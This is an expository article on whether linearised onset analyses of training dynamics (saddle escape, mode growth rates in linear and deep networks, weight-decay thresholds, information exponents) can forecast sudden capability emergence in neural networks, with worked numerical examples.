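# Do onset analyses of training dynamics predict sudden capability emergence?

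## What is an onset analysis, and what would it have to predict?

An onset analysis calculates how a neural network starts to learn something. It takes a state in which the network's weights have almost stopped changing, simplifies the equations of training around that state, and finds which small changes to the weights will grow and how fast. Physicists developed the method to explain how a uniform fluid breaks up into a pattern. In the 1990s, some of them applied it to neural networks, whose training curves often stay flat for a long time and then drop steeply. Language models also acquire some skills within a short part of their training, which raises the question of whether an onset analysis could predict such skills before they appear.

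### Training as motion

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients of a training run: the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule. The task takes the form of a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on the data. The usual learning rule is gradient descent. At each step the computer works out the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises most steeply, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

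θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

where θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Nothing in this process is hidden, as Simon and colleagues point out, since an experimenter can record every weight and every gradient. The trouble is that there are so many weights and that they all affect one another.

Theorists usually replace the steps with gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), the continuous motion that gradient descent approaches as its steps shrink. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, likens it to an overdamped marble, which slides downhill without building momentum. Real training differs because it takes steps of finite size and estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples, which adds noise. The noise may matter little here. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic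 Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that it does not fundamentally alter the sequence of plateaus and drops, though they studied networks with no nonlinear units and assumed a convenient arrangement of the weights. Finite steps are a harder case because, as Farid notes, training at commonly used step sizes runs at the boundary of linear stability.

### One growth rate per direction

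Gradient flow stops wherever the gradient is zero. Such a stationary point may be a minimum, where the loss rises in every direction, or a saddle, where the loss can still fall in some direction, as on a mountain pass. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, usually distinguishes the two. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along them.

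Near a stationary point θ*, the weights can be written as θ* + δ with δ small. The gradient vanishes at θ*, so the gradient nearby is Hδ, where H is the Hessian at θ*, plus terms in δ² and higher. Dropping those terms linearises the dynamics to dδ/dt = −Hδ. The component x of δ along an eigenvector of H with curvature λ then follows dx/dt = ax, with growth rate a = −λ. Each component evolves independently and grows exactly when the loss curves downwards along its eigenvector.

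If a = 1 and x starts at 0.001, then x(t) = 0.001·eᵗ, which reaches 0.01 at t = 2.3, 0.1 at t = 4.6 and 1 at t = 6.9. x spends the first two thirds of that time below 0.1. On an ordinary plot this looks like a wait followed by a jump, but the growth rate a is constant, and the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic plot. In general, the time to reach 1 is ln(1/x(0))/a.

The smallest network that behaves this way has two weights, u and v, and is trained to make their product equal 1, with loss ½(1 − uv)². At u = v = 0 the gradient is zero, and the curvature is −1 along u = v and +1 along u = −v, so the origin is a saddle. If both weights start at x, gradient flow gives dx/dt = x − x³. The linear term alone governs the early growth, and the cubic term later stops it at x = 1. If x starts at 0.001, the loss has fallen by only 2 percent at t = 4.6 but is practically zero by t = 9.2.

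Larger networks show the same pattern. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) reports that training in such networks spends a time of order log(1/ρ) near each saddle, where ρ is the size from which the next component grows, and then moves on in a time of order one. Training that passes near a series of saddles in this way is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, and *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) describes its loss curves as piecewise constant.

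Components emerge one after another because they grow at different rates. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) prove that in linear networks with initial weights of size ε, when the fastest-growing component reaches order one, the next is still of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are their growth rates. If ε = 0.001 and the second component grows half as fast as the first, its size at that point is about 0.03.

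Sometimes the linear term is missing. Rawal and DeWeese (2026) stress in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* that when all the weights of a deep network start very small, the Hessian at the origin need not have any negative eigenvalue. The analysis then has to use the lowest-order term that remains. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) study the "escape directions" that replace the Hessian's eigenvectors in such cases.

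### From heated fluids to hidden units

In 1900 Henri Bénard published the first quantitative experiments on a thin layer of fluid heated from below, in which a honeycomb of convection cells replaces the motionless state. *Henri Bénard and pattern-forming instabilities* (Fauve, 2017) recounts how Lord Rayleigh analysed the problem in 1916. Rayleigh took the motionless layer as his stationary state, kept only the terms linear in the disturbance, and calculated a growth rate for every possible spacing of the cells. All disturbances die out below a critical temperature difference, and just above it a narrow band of them grows, centred on a wavelength of about 2.8 times the depth of the layer.

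Bénard later compared Rayleigh's predicted wavelength and threshold with his own measurements. The wavelength agreed well, but his fluid had started to move at temperature differences orders of magnitude smaller than the predicted threshold. Block found the reason in 1956. A film one molecule thick on the surface stopped the convection, and the convection continued when the bottom was the cooler side, so the driving force was surface tension. Rayleigh's linear analysis had correctly predicted the shape of the first growing component even though it wrongly assumed that the buoyancy of warm fluid drove the motion.

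Even with the right forces in place, the linear equations leave a good deal open. Stripes, squares and hexagons of the critical wavelength all have the same growth rate, and the terms that linearisation drops select among them and fix the strength of the flow. For stripes, the amplitude A obeys dA/dt = μA − βA³ near the threshold, which is the equation of the two-weight network with other constants. For hexagons a quadratic term enters as well and makes the transition discontinuous. The linear growth rate μ is the same in both cases, so it cannot tell a gradual onset from an abrupt one. (The analogy with training has a limit here. Rayleigh's threshold is a setting of the heater, whereas training has no comparable dial that anyone turns up, and "when" means a number of steps.)

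The early applications to neural networks date from 1995. Rawal and DeWeese trace the study of learning plateaus to the physicists Biehl and Schwarze, and Saad and Solla, who studied a "student" network learning to imitate a fixed "teacher" network from a stream of examples. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla tracked the overlap between each student hidden unit and each teacher hidden unit, which measures how closely their weights point in the same direction.

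With three hidden units on each side, the student soon falls into a state in which each of its units resembles all three teacher units equally. The error stays at about 0.02. This symmetric state is a stationary point, and linearising around it gives one growing mode: each student unit's overlap with one teacher unit rises by some amount r, while its overlap with each of the other two falls by r/2. To first order the mode leaves the error unchanged, which explains why the curve stays flat while the units are already drifting apart. For K hidden units its time constant, the time in which it grows by a factor of e, is

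τ = (π/2K)(2K − 1)^½ (2K + 1)^(3/2),

or about 22 for K = 3, in units of time that absorb the learning rate. Saad and Solla drew the initial overlaps from between 0 and 10⁻¹². A mode that starts at the top of that range needs some 25 time constants to reach 0.1, and hence the long plateau.

The analysis also implies that the plateau's length is inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the curves show this. In *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla credit Biehl and Schwarze with the other half of the result, the dependence of the plateau's length on the asymmetry of the starting weights. The agreement is good, but Saad and Solla got their curves by integrating the full equations of the same idealised model, with random inputs of very high dimension. The comparison therefore tests the linearisation but provides little evidence about networks trained on real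 data.

### What counts as emergence

A capability emerges when performance on a task rises from near chance to clearly above it within a short part of training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model's "point of emergence" as the first training step at which the model's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) is the correct one.

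Emergence with model size, unlike emergence during training, is a difference between finished models, where a skill absent from the small ones appears in the large ones. Researchers dispute how real those jumps are. The two kinds of emergence can be linked. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models acquire a given skill earlier on average, and a skill that large models acquire earlier will seem to depend on size if all the models stop training at the same step. Grokking is abrupt generalisation long after the network has fitted its training set. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) instead studies "abrupt learning" in transformers, the architecture of today's language models. In abrupt learning, the network's performance stays poor until the loss drops.

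### Four separate predictions

We might want an onset analysis of a training run to predict which component the network learns first, when and how abruptly it learns it, and what the network finally computes. Some theories address several of these. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a theory of two-layer networks in which each drop in the loss marks a newly learned feature, covers the order, timing and size of the drops. It still makes sense to score the predictions separately, because they draw on different information.

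Predicting the order of onsets requires only a ranking of growth rates, as long as all components start about equally small. Otherwise, the ranking can give the wrong order. For example, a component with growth rate 0.5 that starts at 0.1 reaches 1 at t = 4.6, before a component with growth rate 1 that starts at 0.001.

To predict the timing, the forecaster also needs the value of the growth rate and the starting size. An error of 10 percent in the rate moves the date by about 10 percent, while a tenfold error in the starting size moves it by only 2.3 units of time in the worked example. The learning rule also affects the timing. In student-teacher networks like Saad and Solla's, *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks* reports far shorter plateaus under an optimised rule than under ordinary backpropagation.

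How abrupt a rise looks depends partly on what is plotted. While growth is linear, the climb from 0.1 to 1 takes 2.3/a regardless of the starting value. A smaller start lengthens the plateau before the climb, which makes the rise look sharper without making it faster. The choice of score can make it look sharper still. Baherwani and colleagues use a point of emergence that is defined as a single step, so it gives the time of the change but not its duration. They also plotted the probability of the correct token, which jumps between one saved checkpoint and the next. For most of training, those checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a rise spread over several hundred steps would look the same.

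The linearised equations cannot describe the final network, because their solutions grow without limit. To describe where the student ends up, Saad and Solla had to linearise a second time, around the fully specialised solution. They found a maximum learning rate above which the student cannot reach that solution. When the teacher has more hidden units than the student, they could not describe the approach to the final state in closed form. Someone could therefore predict the end of the plateau correctly and still be wrong about what follows.

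### Forecasts and later explanations

An onset analysis is easier to fit after the event than to use as a forecast. Two numbers, a and x(0), determine when the growing component reaches 1, so some pair of values will fit any single plateau. In a real network, the analyst also chooses which of millions of directions to follow and which score counts as the capability. Knowing the outcome makes it easier to choose values, a direction and a score that fit it. A forecast can fail because it must fix all of these beforehand.

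The most demanding forecast derives the growth rate from the data and the initial weights before training begins. A weaker one extrapolates from a measurement made during the plateau, which still counts as a forecast if the predicted date is recorded before the drop. When the calculation was done may matter less than whether it has constants that can be adjusted to fit the result. Rayleigh wrote sixteen years after Bénard's experiments, but he had no free constant to adjust, so comparing his theory with the experiments could expose his mistake. Simon and colleagues hold any theory of training to the same standard. They ask for quantitative claims that simple, repeatable measurements can check, and a statement of where the theory breaks down.

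Much of the evidence on language models is retrospective. Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns (which record how strongly the model draws on each earlier token) from the first checkpoint with a skill into the last checkpoint without it, and recovered most of the missing performance. This is good evidence about the cause, but it can't serve as a warning because the experiment requires a model that already has the skill. A precursor, a measurable quantity that changes before the capability does, is closer to a warning. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* reports one for small transformers, in which attention moves gradually towards its final pattern before the loss drops. But a researcher who starts from a known capability and searches backwards for its precursor will miss the quantities that grew just as steadily without a capability following. A forecaster would have to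 count those as false alarms.

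## Which directions grow first from a small initialisation?

We can calculate every growth rate in a two-layer linear network from the data before training begins. This network multiplies its input by one weight matrix and the result by a second, with no nonlinear units in between. It can compute only linear functions of its input, but its loss curve can still have plateaus and sudden drops because its weights multiply one another.

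### Growth rates from the data

Suppose such a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which vary independently around zero with variance 1. It has to learn two outputs, y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ + 2x₂. Each hidden unit has a vector u of incoming weights and a vector v of outgoing weights, and the whole network computes Wx, where W is the sum of vuᵀ over all hidden units. If the loss is half the mean squared error, gradient flow gives every unit the same pair of equations:

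dv/dt = (Σyx − WΣxx)u, du/dt = (Σyx − WΣxx)ᵀv.

Σyx is the input-output correlation matrix, the average of yxᵀ over the data, and Σxx is the average of xxᵀ. The bracket is the part of the correlation that the network has not yet learned.

Both right-hand sides vanish when all the weights are zero, so that state is a stationary point. If the weights start at a small size ε, W is only of order ε² and drops out of the linearised equations:

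dv/dt = Σyx u, du/dt = Σyxᵀ v.

A singular value decomposition solves these equations by splitting Σyx into a sum of terms sₖqₖrₖᵀ. The rₖ are perpendicular directions in the input, the qₖ are perpendicular directions in the output, and the singular value sₖ measures how strongly the data link the two. The component of u along rₖ grows at a rate of sₖ times the component of v along qₖ, and the component of v grows at a rate of sₖ times the component of u. Their sum therefore grows as exp(sₖt), while their difference decays as exp(−sₖt). Each singular value is the growth rate of one mode, so the mode with the largest singular value grows fastest.

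In the example, Σyx has 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it, so its singular values are 3 and 1. The stronger mode links the sum of the inputs to the sum of the outputs, and the weaker one links the difference between the inputs to the difference between the outputs. The network therefore first learns to output 1.5(x₁ + x₂) for both y₁ and y₂, and only later learns how they differ. Because each mode involves both outputs, the network does not learn y₁ before y₂.

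### How far the leading mode pulls ahead

Ranking components by growth rate is of little use if the second follows close behind the first. Zhang and colleagues show that the second component is of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) when the first reaches order one. This is because the first takes time ln(1/ε)/s₁ to get there, and in that time the second grows only by a factor of ε^(−s₂/s₁).

If two components start at ε = 0.001 and grow exponentially at rates of 3 and 1, the faster one reaches 1 after 2.3 units of time. By then the slower one has grown tenfold, to 0.01. If its growth rate were 2.7, it would have grown about 500-fold, to 0.5, and one would not clearly emerge before the other. Starting from smaller weights hardly helps when the rates are this close, because ε would have to be 10⁻²⁰ to hold the second component down to 0.01.

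When growth rates are close, the random starting weights also matter more. A mode's strength in W is the sum, over the hidden units, of the products of its incoming and outgoing components. With starting strengths around 10⁻⁶, the mode with s = 2.7 catches up with the leading mode if it starts four times as strong, while the mode with s = 1 would have to start about 7,000 times as strong. In a network with only two hidden units, Gaussian starting weights give the s = 2.7 mode the fourfold advantage about one time in five, according to the linear equations alone. With hundreds of units, such differences average out.

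While one mode dominates, the incoming weights of every hidden unit line up with r₁ and the outgoing weights with q₁, so W is close to a matrix of rank one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low-rank weights of such networks to this separation, which comes from the data. Since all the units share the same fast direction, adding more should make little difference as long as there are enough to learn every mode. In their simulations, wider linear networks did have much the same loss curves.

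### The exact curve of a mode

The linear equations hold only while the weights are small. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the full equations under two assumptions. First, the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated and of equal variance), so Σxx is the identity matrix. Second, at the start of training, each mode uses its own direction in the space of hidden units, perpendicular to those of the other modes, and its incoming and outgoing weights have the same size p.

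Under these assumptions the modes never affect one another. Each follows dp/dt = p(s − p²), which is the equation of the two-weight network with a target of s in place of 1. The strength of the mode is m = p², and it obeys

dm/dt = 2m(s − m).

While m is small it grows at rate 2s, because it is the product of two weights that each grow at rate s. From a starting strength m₀, the solution is the S-shaped curve, or sigmoid,

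m(t) = s / (1 + (s/m₀ − 1)e^(−2st)).

It reaches half its final value at t = ln(s/m₀ − 1)/(2s), and it takes ln(81)/(2s), or about 2.2/s, to rise from 10 to 90 percent of that value.

Weights of 0.001 correspond to m₀ = 10⁻⁶. The mode with s = 3 has a half-time of 2.5 and a rise time of 0.73, and the mode with s = 1 has a half-time of 6.9 and a rise time of 2.2. The loss starts at 5 and drops to 0.5 as the first mode rises. It stays near 0.5 for about three units of time, until the second mode passes 10 percent of its final strength, and then falls to zero. With singular values of 3 and 2.7, the loss has no such plateau, because the second mode has already reached 20 percent when the first reaches half.

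A forecaster using only the linear equations could predict the timing almost exactly, but would overestimate the strength by a factor of two. Under those equations, m grows as m₀e^(2st) and reaches s at t = ln(s/m₀)/(2s). This time differs from the exact half-time by less than a millionth of a unit in both cases, but the true strength at that moment is s/2.

The agreement arises because the ratio m/(s − m) in the exact solution grows exponentially at the constant rate 2s throughout training and reaches 1 at the half-time, while the extrapolation uses m/s, which is nearly equal to that ratio when m is small. The rate stays constant because no other mode interferes. When the sum mode is half learned, the difference mode has a strength of only 0.00014, and it keeps growing at its original rate while the sum mode saturates. An extrapolation from the start of training can therefore predict the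 time of the second drop as accurately as that of the first.

Random starting weights violate the second assumption. The modes then overlap in the hidden layer and compete until their directions are perpendicular. Saxe and colleagues tested how much this matters by training networks on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features that followed a five-level binary tree. They tracked seven modes of different strengths. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the sigmoids reasonably well, although competition delayed learning relative to the formula. A network with nonlinear (tanh) units also followed the sigmoids reasonably well, but Saxe and colleagues caution that this probably depends on the problem.

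### The same task with one layer

A single weight matrix can learn the example equally well, but without a plateau. The matrix follows dW/dt = Σyx − WΣxx. At W = 0, dW/dt = Σyx, which is not zero, so the starting point is not stationary and there is no onset to analyse. With whitened inputs, each mode obeys dm/dt = s − m and rises as s(1 − e^(−t)). The loss falls fastest at the start, and both modes reach half their final strength at t = 0.69, whatever their singular values.

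The data and the final function are the same as before, so the plateau must come from the weights multiplying one another. This multiplication also makes learning speed depend on s. In the two-layer network, each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weights, so s sets the growth rate of the weights, whereas in the one-layer network s only adds a constant term to the gradient.

### What changes the prediction

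The next table shows the half-times of the two modes when one condition of the example is changed at a time. The starting strength is 10⁻⁶ unless the table gives a different value.

| Condition | Sum mode | Difference mode |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Inputs correlated at −0.5 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Inputs correlated at −0.8 | 12.4 | 3.8 |
| Starting strength 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Weight penalty 0.5 | 2.9 | 13.1 |
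| Weight penalty 1.5 | 4.7 | never |

Correlations between inputs change the growth rates even when the rule that links inputs to outputs stays the same. If x₁ tends to be high when x₂ is low, their sum varies little and their difference varies a lot. At a correlation of −0.5, the two singular values are both 1.5 and the modes rise almost together. Zhang and colleagues brought the singular values closer together in a linear network with 100 hidden units and three modes, and the plateaus shortened. Once the values were equal, only the first plateau remained, and the network went straight from computing nothing to computing the full solution.

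At a correlation of −0.8 the order reverses. The singular values become 0.6 for the sum mode and 1.8 for the difference mode, although the network is learning the same function. Each mode obeys dm/dt = 2m(s − κm), where κ is the variance of its input direction (0.2 for the sum and 1.8 for the difference), and its final strength is s/κ. Learning either mode lowers the loss by 0.9. How much a mode lowers the loss therefore does not determine when it is learned, and its initial growth rate does not determine its final strength. With whitened inputs κ was 1, so the final strength equalled s, which also sets the initial growth rate.

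In this example the modes stay independent because the correlation of the inputs has the same natural directions as the task. In *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) state the general condition that the input-side singular vectors of Σyx must also be eigenvectors of Σxx. Real data seldom meet this condition exactly, and a finite sample will not meet it even when the underlying distribution does. When the condition fails, learning one mode changes the growth rates of the others, and the analyst has to linearise again at the next saddle.

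Zhang and colleagues did this for pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. They calculated the singular value that governs each of two plateaus. For the first plateau, it was between 4.1 and 5.2 in all four pairs. For the second, it was 3.90 when the network had to tell 0 from 1 but only 1.38 for 3 and 5, and the second plateau was longer for the harder pair. They report an approximate match between singular values and plateau lengths. The test is small, but they calculated the growth rates from the data without fitting any parameters.

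No one has yet proved the order in general. Theorists have established the whole sequence of saddles for whitened inputs and specially aligned starting weights. Outside that case, according to Zhang and colleagues, theorists understand the approach to the first saddle well but not the approach to later ones. If the data contain ten modes, a network can have learned exactly five of them in 252 ways, each with its own saddle, and no one yet knows which of these saddles training will approach.

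### Larger starting weights

Raising the starting strength to 0.1 cuts the half-time of the difference mode from 6.9 to 1.1. The mode still takes 2.2 units of time to climb from 10 to 90 percent, but it now starts at 10 percent, so there is no plateau. In simulations with random weights, Zhang and colleagues found that plateaus shortened gradually as the initial scale increased. At intermediate scales, the network still learned the modes roughly in order, with shorter pauses between them.

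Large random weights do more than shorten the wait, because they replace the growth rate itself. Xu and Ziyin (2024), in *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, solved a two-layer linear network exactly for any starting weights, on condition that the data vary along a single direction. Take one input of unit variance, a target output of s times the input, and d hidden units whose weights start at random with typical size σ. For equal learning rates in both layers, the square of the learning speed is then approximately

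s² + (dσ²)².

The first term comes from the correlation in the data, and the second depends only on the inputs and the starting weights. With s = 1 and 100 hidden units, starting weights of size 0.01 make the second term 0.0001, so the singular value determines the learning speed. Starting weights of size 1 make the second term 10,000, and the network learns at a speed of about 100 whatever the target is.

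Theorists call this second case the kernel regime. The network behaves much like the one-layer model, and its loss falls from the first step without plateaus. Some components are still learned before others, but the order depends on how strongly the inputs and starting weights favour each one.

The size of the weights matters less here than the mismatch between the layers. In the exact formula of Xu and Ziyin, the second term vanishes if every unit's incoming and outgoing weights start out equal, however large they are, so the balanced solution of Saxe and colleagues keeps its rate of 2s at any starting strength. Large weights can also produce plateaus if they have low rank. When Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large low-rank weights plus a small random disturbance, the loss first fell exponentially and then went through plateaus and S-shaped drops. The large weights occupied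 only a few modes, and the others still had to grow from almost zero.

### A weight penalty

Practitioners often use weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. If the penalty is β/2 times the sum of all squared weights, it adds a term that shrinks every weight at rate β, so the growth rate of a mode falls from s to s − β. With whitened inputs, the mode's strength m obeys dm/dt = 2m(s − β − m), so s − β replaces s in the half-time, the rise time and the final strength.

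The same penalty affects a weak mode much more than a strong one. With β = 0.5, the half-time of the sum mode rises only from 2.5 to 2.9, but the half-time of the difference mode nearly doubles, from 6.9 to 13.1. The difference mode also ends at half the strength it would otherwise reach. If β exceeds a mode's s, the mode shrinks from the start and the network never learns it.

In terms of the weights, the equation is dp/dt = (s − β)p − p³. This is the amplitude equation for convection stripes, with s − β in the role of μ. An experimenter can therefore vary the penalty β much as Rayleigh could vary the heating. Ladewig and colleagues worked out the effect of doing so. In their main example the singular values are 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3. Above β = 0.95, the best network outputs zero for every input. As β falls past each singular value, one more mode appears, and its weights grow continuously from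 zero in proportion to the square root of the distance from the threshold. A network trained at β = 0.4 will learn the first two modes but never the third.

Ladewig and colleagues derived these thresholds for networks with one hidden layer and data that meet their condition on the inputs, and checked them against simulations. They also cite earlier numerical work in which data that violate the condition produced the same kind of sequence. With more hidden layers, the thresholds are of a different kind because the penalty then makes the zero state stable for every mode.

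Modes grow and decay slowly close to a threshold. When β equals s exactly, the linear term disappears and the mode's weights decay only as 1/√t. In the example with β = 1, the difference mode would need 500,000 units of time to lose half its starting strength of 10⁻⁶. The loss curve would look equally flat whether the mode was growing slowly, shrinking slowly or standing still.

This makes timing far harder to forecast than in training without a penalty. Suppose β is 0.9 and a forecaster estimates s as 1, give or take 10 percent. The growth rate of the weights is then 0.1, give or take 0.1. The half-time is 58 at the central estimate, but it could be as early as 31, or the mode might never emerge.

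## What happens when the linear analysis finds no growing direction?

When a network has three or more layers and all its weights start close to zero, every growth rate at the starting point is nearly zero, yet the network can still learn. The smallest example is a chain of three weights trained to make their product equal 1, with loss ½(1 − w₁w₂w₃)². Near the origin, the loss is approximately ½ − w₁w₂w₃. Every second derivative of that product is either zero or a single weight, so the Hessian is zero at the origin. Theorists call such a point a degenerate saddle. The loss can fall from there, but only slightly at first. With all three weights at 0.01, it is 0.000001 lower than at the origin, compared with 0.0001 lower for a chain of two weights of the same size.

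### Growth that speeds up

If the three weights start at the same size w, gradient flow gives dw/dt = w² − w⁵. While w is small only the first term matters, and dw/dt = w² has the solution

w(t) = 1/(1/w(0) − t).

Starting from 0.01, the weight takes 50 units of time to double and 25 to double again. It reaches 0.1 at t = 90 and would reach 1 at t = 99. Including the neglected term barely changes the timing, with w reaching 0.9 at t = 99.5 instead of 98.9. At t = 90 the loss has fallen by only 0.2 percent, so the drop that follows looks even more sudden than it does after exponential growth.

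The date is also much more sensitive to the starting size. Halving w(0) from 0.01 to 0.005 roughly doubles the wait, from 99 to 199 units of time. Under exponential growth with a rate of 1, the same change would add 0.7 units.

A forecaster who measures w during the plateau can still predict the drop, but only by assuming the right growth law. Here 1/w falls along a straight line that reaches zero at t = 100. A forecaster who saw w double in the first 50 units and assumed exponential growth would expect w to reach 1 at t = 332, more than three times as long as it actually takes.

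### Which unit grows first

Quadratic growth also magnifies small differences between units. Suppose two units each follow dv/dt = v² and start at 0.010 and 0.009. When the first reaches 1, at t = 99, the second is at 0.083. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the second would have been at 0.9 when the first reached 1. The gap is wider when the starting values are smaller. If the units start at 0.0010 and 0.0009, the second is still at 0.009 when the first reaches 1.

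Zhang and colleagues found this separation in linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention layers in transformers. It has several heads, each of which combines information from different positions in a sequence. A head's output is a product of three sets of weights (value, key and query), so each set grows in proportion to the product of the other two. They analysed the leading terms of the equations for this growth, with Gaussian starting weights of size ε. When one head reaches order one, the others are still of order ε. All heads receive the same data, so which one grows first depends only on the random starting weights.

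The data still affect how fast a head grows. For a head that lies along a single direction in the data, the leading equations reduce to dv/dt = 2λv², where v is the head's size and λ measures how strongly that direction correlates with the target. The head becomes large after a time of about 1/(2λv(0)), so a head that starts twice as large along a direction half as strong takes equally long. Under exponential growth, a component that grows half as fast would have to start far more than twice as large to become large at the same time. Ranking directions by strength therefore predicts the order of learning less well here than it does under exponential growth.

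Zhang and colleagues checked two consequences in simulations. Linear self-attention kept its later plateaus when all the directions were made equally strong, unlike linear networks, because its heads still started at different sizes. Adding heads shortened the plateaus, also as expected. If starting sizes are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01, the two largest of four average 0.0103 and 0.0030, and heads growing independently would reach 1 at roughly t = 100 and t = 330. The two largest of a hundred average 0.0251 and 0.0215, and would reach 1 at about t = 39 and t = 46. Zhang and colleagues only conjecture that the same separation occurs for units whose response depends on a higher power of their weights.

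### An escape law for deep networks

Rawal and DeWeese study how long the first plateau lasts in a deep network with nonlinear units. Their networks have any number of layers, a single output and smooth units such as tanh, which pass small signals through almost unchanged. The first r layers start with weights of size ε, and the remaining layers start with weights of ordinary size. The escape time runs from the start of training until the first r layers transmit the signal, on average, at a fixed strength that is still small.

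The data enter the escape law mainly through one number,

Γ = ‖E[yx]‖.

Γ is the length of the vector obtained by multiplying each input vector x by its target y and averaging over the data. It measures how strongly the target correlates with the inputs themselves, rather than with their squares or products. For a fixed architecture and comparable data, the escape time is proportional to 1/Γ, so halving Γ doubles the escape time.

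A chain with one weight per layer shows where the dependence on r comes from. The gradient of each small weight contains the product of the other r − 1 small weights, so

dw/dt = κΓw^(r−1),

where κ is the product of the larger weights, which hardly move. The next table gives the time this equation takes to bring w from ε to 0.1 when κΓ = 1.

| Small layers, r | Dependence on ε | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
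|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2 | log(1/ε) | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | ε⁻¹ | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | ε⁻² | 4,950 | 500,000 |

With three or more small layers, the escape time grows as ε^−(r−2) as ε shrinks, where r is the number of small layers. With four, underestimating ε by 10 percent makes the predicted escape time more than 20 percent too long.

Rawal and DeWeese proved that full nonlinear networks obey the same scaling. In linear networks, gradient flow preserves the difference in squared size between neighbouring layers, so layers that start equally small grow together. Nonlinear units break this rule by an amount that Rawal and DeWeese derived exactly. It depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where σ is the unit's response to an input z. For tanh this is about −⅔z³, which is less than 0.001 in magnitude at z = 0.1. The layers therefore stay nearly equal in size until the network has escaped,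 and one growing quantity describes them all. The width of the layers, the choice of smooth unit and the number of ordinary-sized layers change only the constant factor in the scaling.

### Several features, one escape

A target often has several features, each a nonlinear function of the input along its own direction. Rawal and DeWeese found that all the features begin to emerge together when the network has a single output, whereas the linear networks with two outputs learned theirs one by one.

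This is because y is then a single number, so E[yx] is a single vector. With several outputs it would be a matrix, whose singular values can give several growth rates. With a single output, the network behaves almost linearly near the saddle and grows along E[yx], to which every feature contributes. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the target has two perpendicular features with strengths 3 and 1, the network's overlaps with them keep a ratio of about 3 to 1 as it escapes the saddle.

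Since Γ is the length of a sum of vectors, features can also cancel each other. Two features of strength 1 give a Γ of 2 when they point the same way, but only 0.17 when they are 170 degrees apart, which makes the wait more than eleven times as long. Rawal and DeWeese tested this by rotating two features against each other and by changing the correlations between inputs. Predictions based on Γ were off by 0.8 percent on average. Replacing Γ with the square root of the sum of the features' squared strengths, which ignores angles, raised the average error to 38 percent.

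In joint escape, the network learns only the part of the target that a linear function of the input can capture. Suppose the input is a single Gaussian number x of variance 1 and the target is x³. Then Γ = 3, and the best linear approximation, 3x, removes 60 percent of the loss. The theory does not describe how the network learns the remaining 40 percent, and Rawal and DeWeese leave open whether it would then learn several features in separate stages.

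### How well the escape law predicts

In their main experiment, Rawal and DeWeese simulated networks with one to six small layers. For each r, they fitted the formula's constant factor at the smallest ε and predicted the escape times at the larger ones, which closely matched the simulations. They then used images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, as inputs. They fitted the constant on a single MNIST condition, and the formula predicted escape times for other targets, other starting scales and CIFAR-10. It worked equally well, with a separately fitted constant, when the targets were the images' class labels. The predictions also held when they replaced gradient flow with ordinary gradient descent, with or without random batches.

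These are good tests of how the escape time scales, but the theory cannot predict the escape time itself from the data and initial weights alone, because the constant has to come from a finished run. Ideally, that run would be short. In the values Rawal and DeWeese report for r = 4, the constant changes by just under 10 percent as ε rises from 0.12 to 0.60 of the threshold, while the escape time shrinks about 35-fold. A short run could therefore have forecast an escape time about 35 times as long to within about 10 percent.

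The law also requires Γ > 0. For the target x³ − 3x, the average of yx is zero, so the leading-order theory gives no escape time.

### Targets with no first-order signal

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) derives how many examples training needs for targets of this kind. In one of its settings, the target is a known function f applied to the input's component along a hidden direction in N dimensions. The learner has to find this direction. Its progress is the overlap m between its guess and the true direction, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means correct. When N is large, a random guess is nearly perpendicular, with m around 1/√N.

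The information exponent k is the order of the lowest nonzero derivative of the average loss with respect to m at m = 0. For x³, the exponent is 1, so near m = 0 the loss falls in proportion to m. Subtracting 3x removes the linear part, so x³ − 3x has exponent 3 and the loss falls in proportion to m³. In 3,000 dimensions, where m starts at about 0.018, the initial slope of the loss is about 1,500 times smaller for x³ − 3x than for x³. The exponent of x² is 2.

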